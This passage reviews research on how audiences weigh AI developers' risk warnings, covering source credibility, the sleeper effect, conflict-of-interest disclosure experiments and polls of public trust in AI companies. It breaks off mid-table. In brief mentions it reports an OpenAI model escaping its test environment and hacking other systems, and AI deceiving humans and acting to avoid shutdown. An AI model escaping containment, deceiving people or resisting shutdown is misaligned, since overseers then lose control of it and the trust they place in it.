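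Both experiments therefore support the prediction that audiences give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. But it is obvious which sentencing policy a convict would prefer, and Eagly and colleagues told their readers about the politician's background and audience. Listeners disagree about what an AI company gains by warning of catastrophe, so its name may make some believe the warning more and others less. Those reactions could cancel out, leaving an average effect near zero even if hardly anyone was indifferent to the source.

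A warning can also change how people see the person who gives it. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) showed 808 American adults an excerpt from an opinion article about the risks of marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather. Each version was attributed to the same fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. Although Wilson recommended no policy, the subject sometimes changed what readers thought of his politics and, through that, his credibility. Liberals adjusted their view of his politics most when he warned about marijuana, a danger that American conservatives tend to stress. If AI risk becomes partisan in the same way, a developer's warnings could reduce its credibility with one side even if they are all correct.

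### Readers who already have a view

The effect of a message's source varies a lot between experiments. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, combined 54 data sets from 18 reports to find out when the source matters most. The experiments measured opinions at least twice after the message, about two weeks apart on average. According to theories of the time, people rely on the source when they are unable or unwilling to think hard about the argument. Kumkale and colleagues found this pattern only among people who had no earlier opinion on the subject and could not form one from the message. The source's influence on these people also faded quickly.

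They left out experiments in which participants didn't notice the intended difference in credibility. Their results therefore apply to audiences that see one source as more credible than another, and cannot show how often a company's name leads audiences to see such a difference in practice.

Most people now have some opinion of AI in general, so these experiments suggest that a developer's name should have less effect on whether the public thinks AI is good or bad for society. The name should matter more for a narrow technical claim, such as that a model has not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, because few readers have an opinion on that or could form one from the evidence.

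A more credible source can even be less persuasive. In *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) reported two experiments on when high credibility helps, hurts or makes no difference, and concluded that the reader's initial opinion is an important factor. They interpreted this using the theory that people are persuaded largely by their own thoughts about a message. If so, someone who already agrees may not bother to think of extra supporting arguments when an expert makes the case, but may do so when the advocate is less credible. A safety campaigner might therefore think of more arguments for a warning from a distrusted company than for one from a university.

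### The sleeper effect

Hovland and Weiss questioned the same students again after four weeks. The net opinion change for trusted sources had fallen from 23% to about 12%, and the change for distrusted sources had risen from under 7% to 14%, so trusted sources no longer had an advantage. This delayed rise in the influence of a message that people at first discounted is called the sleeper effect.

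More than half of the students could still name the source when asked. Recall was lowest, at 55%, among those who had not shared the opinion of a distrusted source, and these were the people who could show the effect. This counts against the simplest explanation, that people forget who said something sooner than they forget what was said. Hovland and Weiss instead proposed that the source no longer comes to mind unprompted when people think about the subject. If so, reminding people of the source should make them discount the message again, and Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that it did.

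Later researchers had great trouble reproducing the sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) ran 16 computer-controlled experiments and repeated one of the few earlier successes to find a reliable procedure. For the effect to appear reliably, participants had to note the important arguments as they read, learn the reason for doubt after the message, and then immediately rate the communicator's trustworthiness.

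*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), points to similar conditions. Persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubt made a strong initial impression. Weak arguments don't persuade people even after the doubt fades, and weak doubt doesn't stop people from being persuaded immediately, which leaves no delayed effect. The growth was greater when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the reason for doubt after the message.

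This effect is less likely with a company blog, because readers see the company's name before the first sentence. It is more likely with a clip that circulates without its source, or a talk show whose viewers find out only later that an AI developer owns it. The effect also seems to require attention, so it may be more of a concern with legislative staff than with people half-watching television.

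Hovland and Weiss warned that the sleeper effect might not appear when a communicator and a position are so closely linked that one brings the other to mind. Anyone who remembers a claim about ChatGPT probably remembers OpenAI too. A general claim, such as that AI will soon automate scientific research or that voluntary rules are enough, is easier to separate from the company that made it. The effect would help reassurances and warnings equally, whether they are true or false.

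### Familiar voices

Podcasts add a host whom listeners may have heard for hundreds of hours. Many come to feel they know the host, a one-sided bond psychologists call a parasocial relationship. The older experiments tested the related but simpler question of whether people are more easily persuaded by a speaker they like.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people a message containing either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Some expected to discuss the topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it. Six arguments persuaded this group more than two did, and the communicator's likability made no difference. People who expected to discuss a different topic responded to likability and not to the number of arguments.

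Someone who listens to a podcast while cooking is probably closer to the second group. If so, a likable host could make a developer's claims more persuasive to that listener without adding evidence for them. The host's likability should have less effect on a listener who works on AI policy and expects to use the material. Chaiken's communicator was a stranger, though, and a bond with a host built over months may be stronger or last longer than a liking formed on a first encounter.

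Worchel, Andreoli and Eason (1975) and Andreoli and Worchel (1978) found that live and video messages drew more attention to the speaker than written ones did, which helped trusted speakers and hurt distrusted ones. A developer with a poor reputation might therefore persuade more people with a written report than with its chief executive on camera. A developer could also benefit from the added attention by using a familiar outside presenter, as Google DeepMind does with Hannah Fry on its podcast.

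### Experiments with messages about AI

Only one AI experiment here randomly varied the messenger, and it concerned the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist, saying either that AI saves energy or that it uses a lot. The fifth read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

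The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. Positive texts raised the rating by about 20 points whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. Negative texts lowered it by 28 points when they came from a scientist and 30 when they came from a journalist. Changing the messenger therefore made a difference of two points at most. Views on policy moved less. A negative text raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about five points on a scale of the same length.

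Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, but the messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. That difference was nine points and only just significant, which is about what chance would produce among so many outcomes. Since a nine-point difference was only just significant, the experiment could have missed messenger effects of several points on some questions. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating by Hafner and colleagues (2019), which used four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness and also found that only the content mattered.

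This result does not show that a developer's name makes no difference. The two messengers were much alike, while the two texts about AI made nearly opposite claims. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the same authority, and neither messenger was selling AI. Comparing a scientist with the company that owns the data centres would be a much stronger test of whether the messenger matters.

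Critics often object when developers use language that makes a model sound like a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording affects opinions. They assembled seven or eight pages of published articles about chatbots or recommendation systems and edited them into two versions. Where one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. They excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 718 participants in four groups, one for each combination of topic and version.

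The wording made little or no difference to the 13 opinions measured, which included who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether humans could lose control of it. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of them and was unclear on the other. These results cover a single reading, and Hou and colleagues do not rule out an effect from years of such language.

Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for the change in opinion about society and 37 for safety testing. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the answers are if opinions changed than if they did not, so it measures the strength of the evidence for a change rather than the size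 of the change.

Another reason the result for safety testing is the weaker of the two is that participants answered different questions about testing before and after they read the packet. The order was always the same, so the difference in questions could explain part of the change. The question about society was the same both times, but the analysis compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and some may have guessed what the experimenters expected. Surprisingly, it was unclear whether reading the packet made people more worried about losing control of AI, even though one excerpt compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons.

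Existential risk was the least compelling of six message themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups.

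The experiment compared messages with each other, so it shows which ones people preferred, not how much any of them changed opinions. A message can be less compelling than one about jobs and still alarm its readers, as the Doomsday packet did. But the result fits poorly with the theory that developers talk about extinction because it sells. The general public found extinction the least compelling message tested, so if developers do talk about it for that reason, it must persuade investors or politicians.

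The closest evidence on developers as messengers comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with American liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what sounded like conjecture in July now sounded real.

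Engagious was looking for a script that would build support for safety rules, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. It also used different participants in each round and did not assign them to scripts at random. No group heard the same warning from an independent scientist, so conservatives may have rejected the executives or just found the warning far-fetched. Still, the result is a reason to expect that a developer's account of a specific event will persuade more people than its chief executive's opinion about the future.

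### Putting a developer's name to the test

None of these AI experiments showed one group a risk statement credited to a developer and another group the same statement credited to an independent body. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, because the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both published accounts of the same testing incident. An experimenter could take a sentence on which they agree and credit it to either one without deceiving participants. A third group should see the sentence with no source named, to provide the baseline that Hovland and Weiss lacked, and a fourth should see it credited to a rival developer.

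Half of each group should read an alarming finding and the other half a reassuring one. If people simply distrust companies, a developer's name will weaken both findings. If they think companies play risks down, the name will weaken the reassuring finding and strengthen the alarming one. If they think companies exaggerate risks, it will do the reverse. Participants should also say what they believe the source wants them to think, because opposite suspicions could otherwise cancel out and look like indifference. A second questionnaire a month later, with a reminder of the source for half the participants, would test for a sleeper effect.

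Even that experiment would measure only perceived credibility. To learn whether naming the source helps people judge correctly, the experimenter would need to use some statements that later evidence confirmed and some that it refuted, then test whether people who saw the source were better at telling them apart.

Until someone has done this, the older research suggests how audiences might treat developers. A distrusted developer's name probably will not stop people from learning the facts in a report, and it should matter less to people who already have an opinion. An admission should gain credibility when people agree that it hurts the company, as they probably would if the company reported a break-in by its own model. The 16-point gap at Yale cannot be used to estimate the size of these effects, because it came from 61 students in 1951 and depended heavily on *Pravda*, which only 1% of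 the class trusted.

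## Experiments on disclosing funding and interests

A disclosure goes beyond naming the source by giving the audience a reason for doubt, for example that a drug company paid for a trial or that an adviser earns more if the client spends more. To benefit from a disclosure, people have to notice it, understand what it implies about the message, and adjust their beliefs by about the right amount. Supporters of disclosure often hope that speakers will also behave better when the audience knows about the money. Most of the experiments come from medicine or from games played for small sums, and disclosure was much more effective at producing some of these results than others.

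### Drug-company funding

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, wrote summaries of clinical trials for three invented drugs and sent them to 503 American specialists in internal medicine. The 269 who answered (53.5%) each read three summaries, one of a rigorous trial, one of a middling trial and one of a weak trial. One summary named a large drug company as the funder, one named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and one named no funder. The researchers matched funders to trials at random.

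The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. Their odds of being more willing to prescribe were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a middling one, and 36% lower after a weak one. Compared with no funding statement, naming a drug company as the funder also cut the odds of a better rating by 37% for the trial's rigour, 29% for confidence in its results and 32% for willingness to prescribe. The effect on willingness to prescribe was about as large as that of a drop from a middling trial to a weak one. Compared with NIH funding, company funding roughly halved the odds of being more willing to prescribe.

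The doctors marked down company-funded trials by a similar amount whether the trials were rigorous or weak, which worried the researchers. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility". The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, also thought doctors should judge trials by the quality of the full report.

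A doctor writing on the journal's own blog disagreed. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that a company can leave a negative trial unpublished, compare its drug with a weak alternative, or switch to whichever outcome looks best, and the published trial may still look rigorous. On this view, the funder's name is evidence about what the summary leaves out. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* accepts that this could make it rational to discount company trials. But it adds that a list of scandals doesn't show how much more biased those trials are on the whole, so nobody can say how large the discount should be. Kesselheim and colleagues could not have measured that either, because the drugs in their study were imaginary and there was no true answer to compare the doctors' judgments with.

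Other experiments cast doubt on whether doctors, in ordinary reading, trust research less when a company funded it. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave each of 354 French general practitioners one of 75 real summaries of company-funded trials, all with conclusions that favoured the drug. The summary came with no funding statement, with the funder's name, or with the funder's name and the researchers' financial ties. On a scale from 0 to 10, the doctors' confidence in the conclusions was 0.2 points higher with the funder's name alone than with no statement, and 0.4 points lower with the funder's name and the ties. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment could detect only a large effect, and its results are still compatible with a fall of a full point.

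*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized study of Dutch psychiatrists, also found that a funding disclosure did not change how reliable or relevant the psychiatrists thought a trial was. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive outcome.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the American experiment drew more attention to the funding. According to the NEJM post, the American doctors knew that the study was about funding disclosure, and each saw different funding statements side by side. The French doctors did not know what the study was testing and read only one summary, which named the funder in a short line after the conclusions. They may have missed the name, or seen it and considered it unimportant. Many doctors say they would discount a study with a conflict of interest, but they may do so only when something reminds them to.

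### What people take a disclosure to mean

People can notice a conflict of interest without changing their minds. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports three Australian experiments in which participants read about a scientific claim and a critic who disputed it. Students' belief in the claim depended partly on whether the critic had a vested interest. An online sample and a sample of the general public were largely insensitive to vested interest, but they did respond to whether the critic had relevant expertise. These groups had only 105 to 110 people each, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect.

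People also make exceptions for those they know. A 1998 study by Gibbons and others found that many patients accepted that drug company gifts might sway doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being swayed. A podcast audience may make the same exception for a familiar host.

A disclosure can even make a message more persuasive. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, showed people blog posts with or without a statement of the blogger's conflict of interest. Those who saw the disclosure had a more favourable view of the blogger's recommendation and of the sponsoring organisation. They seem to have assumed, without much thought, that a company would pay only someone who knew the subject. The effect was weaker when they stopped to think about the disclosure.

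Sometimes a disclosure lowers trust, but people follow the advice anyway. For *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 passers-by in Pittsburgh, half as advisers and half as choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice lotteries, A or B. In a trial run without advisers, 98% of people had preferred the prizes in A. Some advisers would get a prize only if the chooser picked B, and some of these advisers had to disclose this to the chooser in writing. The adviser then watched the chooser decide.

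The share of choosers who picked B, the worse lottery, was 42% when the adviser did not disclose the conflict and 76% when the adviser did. Among choosers whose adviser had recommended B, those who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable about turning it down. Sah and colleagues compare this to being approached by someone begging in the street, because the adviser has in effect said "this will benefit me" and refusing has become awkward. In later experiments, the pressure was lower when somebody other than the adviser made the disclosure, and when the chooser could decide in private or change their mind afterwards.

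Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, identify another source of the pressure, the worry that rejecting advice straight after a disclosure may look like an accusation of dishonesty. They found that people had this worry whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory and whether the conflict was large or small. Again, people worried less when an outsider made the disclosure.

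### Correcting by the right amount

Testing whether people make a large enough correction requires a question with a known answer. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins. Cain's doctoral thesis, which has the same main title, gives the details. Each of the 147 student participants acted as either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers could examine a jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down a guess. They earned more the closer their guess was to the true value.

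In one group, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guess was too high. In one of those two groups, estimators saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion about how the adviser was paid. The six jars held an average of $18.16.

| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
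| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Distance between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error against the true value | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's error against what unbiased advisers believed | $3.41 | $4.52 | $6.20 |

Estimators who knew of the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. But the advice they received was $4 worse, so their guesses were higher and, on average, less accurate.

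With disclosure, the average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right, but disclosure made individual errors larger because the guesses were more scattered, with some far too high and others far too low. Students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice pushed their guesses towards the true value. Judged against that value, a hidden conflict did them no measurable harm. Cain and colleagues added the table's last row to remove the effect of this general underestimation. It compares guesses with the private estimates of advisers who had no reason to exaggerate.

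*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated the listeners' half of the experiment online, using photographs of jars and the average advice from the original. Robertson, who later worked on the study of American doctors, got much the same result. People's estimates differed from those of unbiased advisers by an average of $3.56 when the advice was unbiased, $4.85 when the adviser had a hidden conflict of interest, and $6.49 when the conflict was disclosed.

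Robertson also asked some people to guess without advice, and they missed the true value by $11.65 on average. This explains why disclosure helped so little. Someone who learns that the only expert is biased can either follow bad advice or make a worse guess alone. Disclosure did help when people could also consult an unbiased adviser. It should also help when the expert knows little more than the listener, because the listener then loses little by ignoring the advice. Robertson also found that disclosing a conflict may hurt people when the advice is sound. Kesselheim and colleagues had the same worry about rigorous trials.

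Knowing which way an adviser is biased may not help much. Cain's thesis describes an experiment, run with Moore, in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, some that it came from someone who wanted a low one, some that it was random, and some that its author "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another. The misleading figures strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

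Warnings given before an argument have worked better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a few sentences saying that chatbots can be told to persuade and may present one side of an issue cut the effect of a persuasive political conversation by about 48%. Also revealing which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. People may find it easier to resist an argument they expect than to ignore a number they have already seen. The topics were political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments cannot show whether the warning would protect people from false claims without also making them resist true ones.

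### Effects on the speaker

In the coin experiment, disclosure changed the advisers more than the listeners. Advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested values $7.10 above their own private estimates, compared with $3.32 for those with a hidden conflict. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports experiments on both mechanisms.

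Disclosure also increased the bias in advice when 261 people estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses. This time each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose this and $255,394 when they did. Estimators discounted the advice more reliably than in the coin experiment, but Cain reports that disclosure affected both sides' earnings much as it had in that experiment.

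Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that when advisers had reputations to protect, their advice showed little bias until disclosure was introduced. If that holds outside the laboratory, a disclosure rule could weaken the restraint that concern for reputation already places on advisers.

Disclosure can improve advice by leading people to avoid conflicts of interest. In an experiment reported by Medical Xpress (2014), advisers could accept or decline a payment scheme that would give them such a conflict. Without disclosure, 63% accepted it. When they knew they would have to disclose the conflict, 33% did, and the advice was less biased as a result. In the same project, advisers who had no choice about the conflict gave more biased advice when they disclosed it, as in the coin experiment.

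Sah and Feiler (2020) list three more papers, by Church and Kuang, by Koch and Schmidt, and by Sah, in which disclosure improved the advice. Possible reasons include feedback, penalties for bad advice, and professional norms, since a disclosure may remind a doctor or financial adviser that the client comes first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results would carry over to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In practice, much bias is unintentional, and the listener has no proof that the adviser is lying.

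Evidence from American medicine is also mixed. Deck and Tracy cite one study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, both branded and generic. In another, a federal disclosure law barely changed average payments from drug companies to doctors but concentrated them on fewer doctors.

Developers' own videos and podcasts resemble the experiments in which advisers could not avoid a conflict of interest, because a developer such as OpenAI will always have an interest in what people believe about it. Paying an outside podcaster is optional, however, and a podcaster who had to disclose the payment might turn it down.

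### A logo on a video or podcast

None of these experiments used a developer's safety video, so applying their results to one takes some guesswork. Viewers should notice the company's name in a video on its own channel, since it is usually on screen throughout, whereas the French doctors saw the name once, in a line at the end. Viewers may miss the connection to the company when someone posts a clip elsewhere, or when a paid partnership is mentioned only briefly at the start of an hour-long show.

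Understanding a disclosure is harder. A viewer who sees Anthropic's logo learns that Anthropic paid, but not who wrote the questions, whether a lawyer or press officer approved the final cut, or which topics the guest refused to discuss. The doctors who discounted company trials had the same difficulty, and used the funder's name to guess at what they could not see. Viewers can make the same guess from a logo, but it looks the same on candid and evasive episodes, so it doesn't help them tell the two apart.

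The estimators knew from the note under the coin-jar advice that the adviser wanted a high guess. Viewers can't learn the direction of the bias from a developer's name in the same way, because people disagree about which way developers lean. Two viewers who both conscientiously correct for that bias could end up with views further apart than before.

The social pressure that Sah and colleagues found should matter little to someone listening alone. It could matter more to a legislator's aide who hears a company's policy team acknowledge their commercial interest and then has to reject their advice in person. People listening alone probably face the opposite risk, that disclosure makes them trust the speaker more. If an outside podcaster says that a developer is sponsoring an episode, they may take it as a sign that the podcaster is an expert on AI.

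It is unclear how a disclosure affects the people making the programme. A presenter may feel free to be one-sided because everybody can see whose programme it is. A staff researcher with a professional reputation might instead take more care when the company's name is attached.

*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) recommends involving an outside party in disclosures and encouraging people to think about them before they decide. Kesselheim and colleagues wanted companies to go beyond naming the funder by publishing their research plans, reporting all their results and letting independent reviewers assess the outcomes. A podcast could similarly link to the full test results and an outside review of them. That would give listeners the kind of unbiased advice that made disclosure useful in Robertson's experiment. But Robertson also found that people are poor judges of when they need such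 advice, so many listeners would probably not click the link.

It would take less effort to say who had control, as METR's reviewers did at the top of their October review of Anthropic's risk report. A presenter could do the same in ten seconds. Listeners would then know whether the company could cut an awkward answer and whether it had done so, which they cannot learn from a logo.

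## Surveys and interviews on whom the public and policymakers believe

In the experiments on messengers and disclosures, people reacted to one message from one source. Pollsters usually ask more broadly whether people trust AI companies. Some ask whether people trust the companies to make decisions about AI, some ask about using it responsibly, and a few ask about telling the truth about its risks. News reports often treat the answers to these different questions as interchangeable.

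Someone who doesn't want OpenAI to decide how AI develops may still believe OpenAI when it rates its own model as dangerous, just as a passenger can believe an airline's report of an engine failure without wanting airlines to write the safety rules. Only asking whether people think a company is telling the truth comes close to measuring perceived credibility, and pollsters seem to ask that question least.

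### Trust to make decisions

The largest of these surveys comes from a developer. For the first wave of its Public Record, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any institution listed. More trusted state and local government (19%), the federal government (20%), international bodies (20%) and independent experts (43%).

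Reporting low public trust in AI companies probably did Anthropic little harm, because the figure covers the companies as a group. The admission seems to go against the company's interest, but the result also supports the proposals Anthropic promotes on the same page for mandatory independent safety testing and a government power to block or recall dangerous systems.

The 15% figure could still be accurate, since YouGov collected the answers, Anthropic published the sample design, and the margin of sampling error is only 0.6 points. But a large sample doesn't correct for the choice of questions, and Anthropic also chose which results to include in what it calls a "snapshot". Some of the published results were less convenient for the company. When respondents were asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three measures,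 and 27% included slowing AI development.

About 6% of the sample used AI every day both at work and at home. These people trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than others did, yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the whole sample. So even if a developer's communication made people trust the developer more, they might not want less oversight.

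Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. It covered "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed them. For both, respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators or independent scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop the technology, with technology companies in fourth place.

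The institute has a strong position on this question. It organised the 2023 call for a moratorium, and in October 2025, the month the survey ended, it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Respondents also read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned "enormous benefits", "extreme risks" and the possibility of AI improving itself within weeks. Reading this just before answering may have made them favour more caution.

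Johnson (2026) writes in the TIME opinion article *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters do not trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

### Trust to act responsibly

According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. But Gallup asked about businesses in general, so some people may have been thinking of companies that use AI, such as banks, rather than those that develop it.

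The Pew Research Center came closer to asking about AI developers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of 5,119 adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The overall figure was the same in 2024, but since then it had fallen from 60% to 53% among Republicans and risen from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

A poll by CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 people whether they trusted individual technology leaders to act responsibly. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that a majority distrusted each of nine leaders. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, though 65% did not trust him. About 75% distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei. TechSpot, which describes the respondents as young people, reports that 24% trusted Amodei, compared with 30% for Elon Musk and 29% for Mark Zuckerberg.

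The poll shows no sign that years of public warnings have given Amodei a reputation for responsibility. But the shares who trusted and distrusted him add up to nearly 100%, so respondents apparently had little opportunity to say they had no opinion, and many may barely have known who he was.

When a poll does allow for that, the results change a lot. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives figures from the polling company Morning Consult, which asks whether people trust a brand to do the right thing. In March and April 2026, 73% of Americans had no opinion about Anthropic, 17% trusted it and 9% did not. For OpenAI, 44% had no opinion, 32% trusted it and 23% did not. More people trusted each company than distrusted it, but in a separate Morning Consult survey in May, the share of people who thought AI companies in general could not be trusted to use AI responsibly was 14 points higher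 than the share who thought they could.

AI companies' deficit of 14 points is smaller than the federal government's deficit of 28 points in the same survey. In Anthropic's survey, AI companies ranked below the federal government. The two surveys used different samples and answer options, but the difference in their questions may explain the reversal. A person can think that AI companies handle the technology more competently than the government does and still prefer that elected officials decide what happens to it.

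Some widely reported figures measure none of these kinds of trust. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held this view in an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre. Pew had found 63% in February. People may think AI is moving too fast because they do not believe developers' reassurances, or because they believe developers' warnings.

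### Trust to tell the truth

Morning Consult came closest to asking whether people believe AI developers about risk. In its May survey, 1,048 adults picked the statements they agreed with from a list about US AI companies. Thirteen percent agreed that the companies are "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products", while 33% agreed that they "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks". Twelve percent called the companies' leaders generally credible and trustworthy.

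The other 87% do not necessarily think the companies are hiding something. Many people must have agreed with very few statements, since even the most popular positive one, that AI companies help make information easier to access, got only 31%. Comparing the two answers about risk is more useful. About two and a half times as many people said the companies play risks down as said they are open about them. But Laughlin lists no statement accusing the companies of exaggerating risks, so the survey cannot show how many people think they do.

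Edelman, a public relations firm, asked people in five countries in October 2025 whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) gives these percentages:

| Trusted to tell the truth about generative AI | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friends and family | 71% | 71% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
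| Someone like me | 68% | 68% | 62% | 78% | 87% |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 53% | 60% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| My own chief executive (employees only) | 50% | 52% | 46% | 67% | 83% |
| Chief executives in general | 27% | 32% | 33% | 54% | 83% |
| Government leaders | 24% | 28% | 29% | 38% | not asked |

Edelman asked about chief executives of all kinds, so the 27% for the United States does not measure trust in Altman or Amodei specifically. The category "scientists or AI researchers" is also hard to interpret, because many of the best-known AI researchers work for developers. People might trust a researcher who presents a company's safety tests as much as they trust scientists (53%), as little as they trust chief executives (27%), or somewhere in between.

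American employees trusted their own chief executive more than chief executives in general (50% versus 27%). Patients made the same exception for their own doctor. If podcast listeners do so for a familiar host, polls about "AI companies" could understate how much listeners believe a developer's message when that host delivers it. Edelman, a public relations firm that sells this kind of advice, recommends that companies "speak through peers".

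An earlier Edelman survey, reported by Fortune (2024), found the same order for innovations in general. In that survey, 74% of respondents trusted scientists and their own peers to inform them, while 51% trusted chief executives. Edelman's Tonia Ries thought this was partly because people see scientists and peers as relatively independent. If so, a developer's scientists may lose some of that advantage when people learn who employs them.

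In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people trusted university AI researchers most for guidance on AI safety, and also trusted international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. Bryson Gillette also scored people on their knowledge of AI's current abilities. The 15% of adults who answered at most seven of 16 questions correctly trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities or nonprofits. They were also the only group to put technology companies first when asked who should determine how to develop advanced AI.

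The low scorers may believe companies because they know too little to doubt them, but they were also younger and less educated than average, and the survey cannot separate those differences from knowledge. A lack of knowledge also does not easily explain why people who described themselves as advanced or expert, and those who used AI often, were more open to company involvement too.

Another problem is that a high quiz score may partly show that someone has heard and believed what developers published. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already act to avoid being shut down, and some of the best-known evidence for both comes from developers' own experiments. High scorers were nevertheless less inclined to rely on those companies for guidance.

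### How people see AI scientists

Most polls mix competence and honesty. Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked about them separately in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025). They used representative samples of 1,538 to 1,716 American adults to compare AI scientists with climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and a higher score in the table is always more favourable.

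| Quality | Type | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent | Credibility | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
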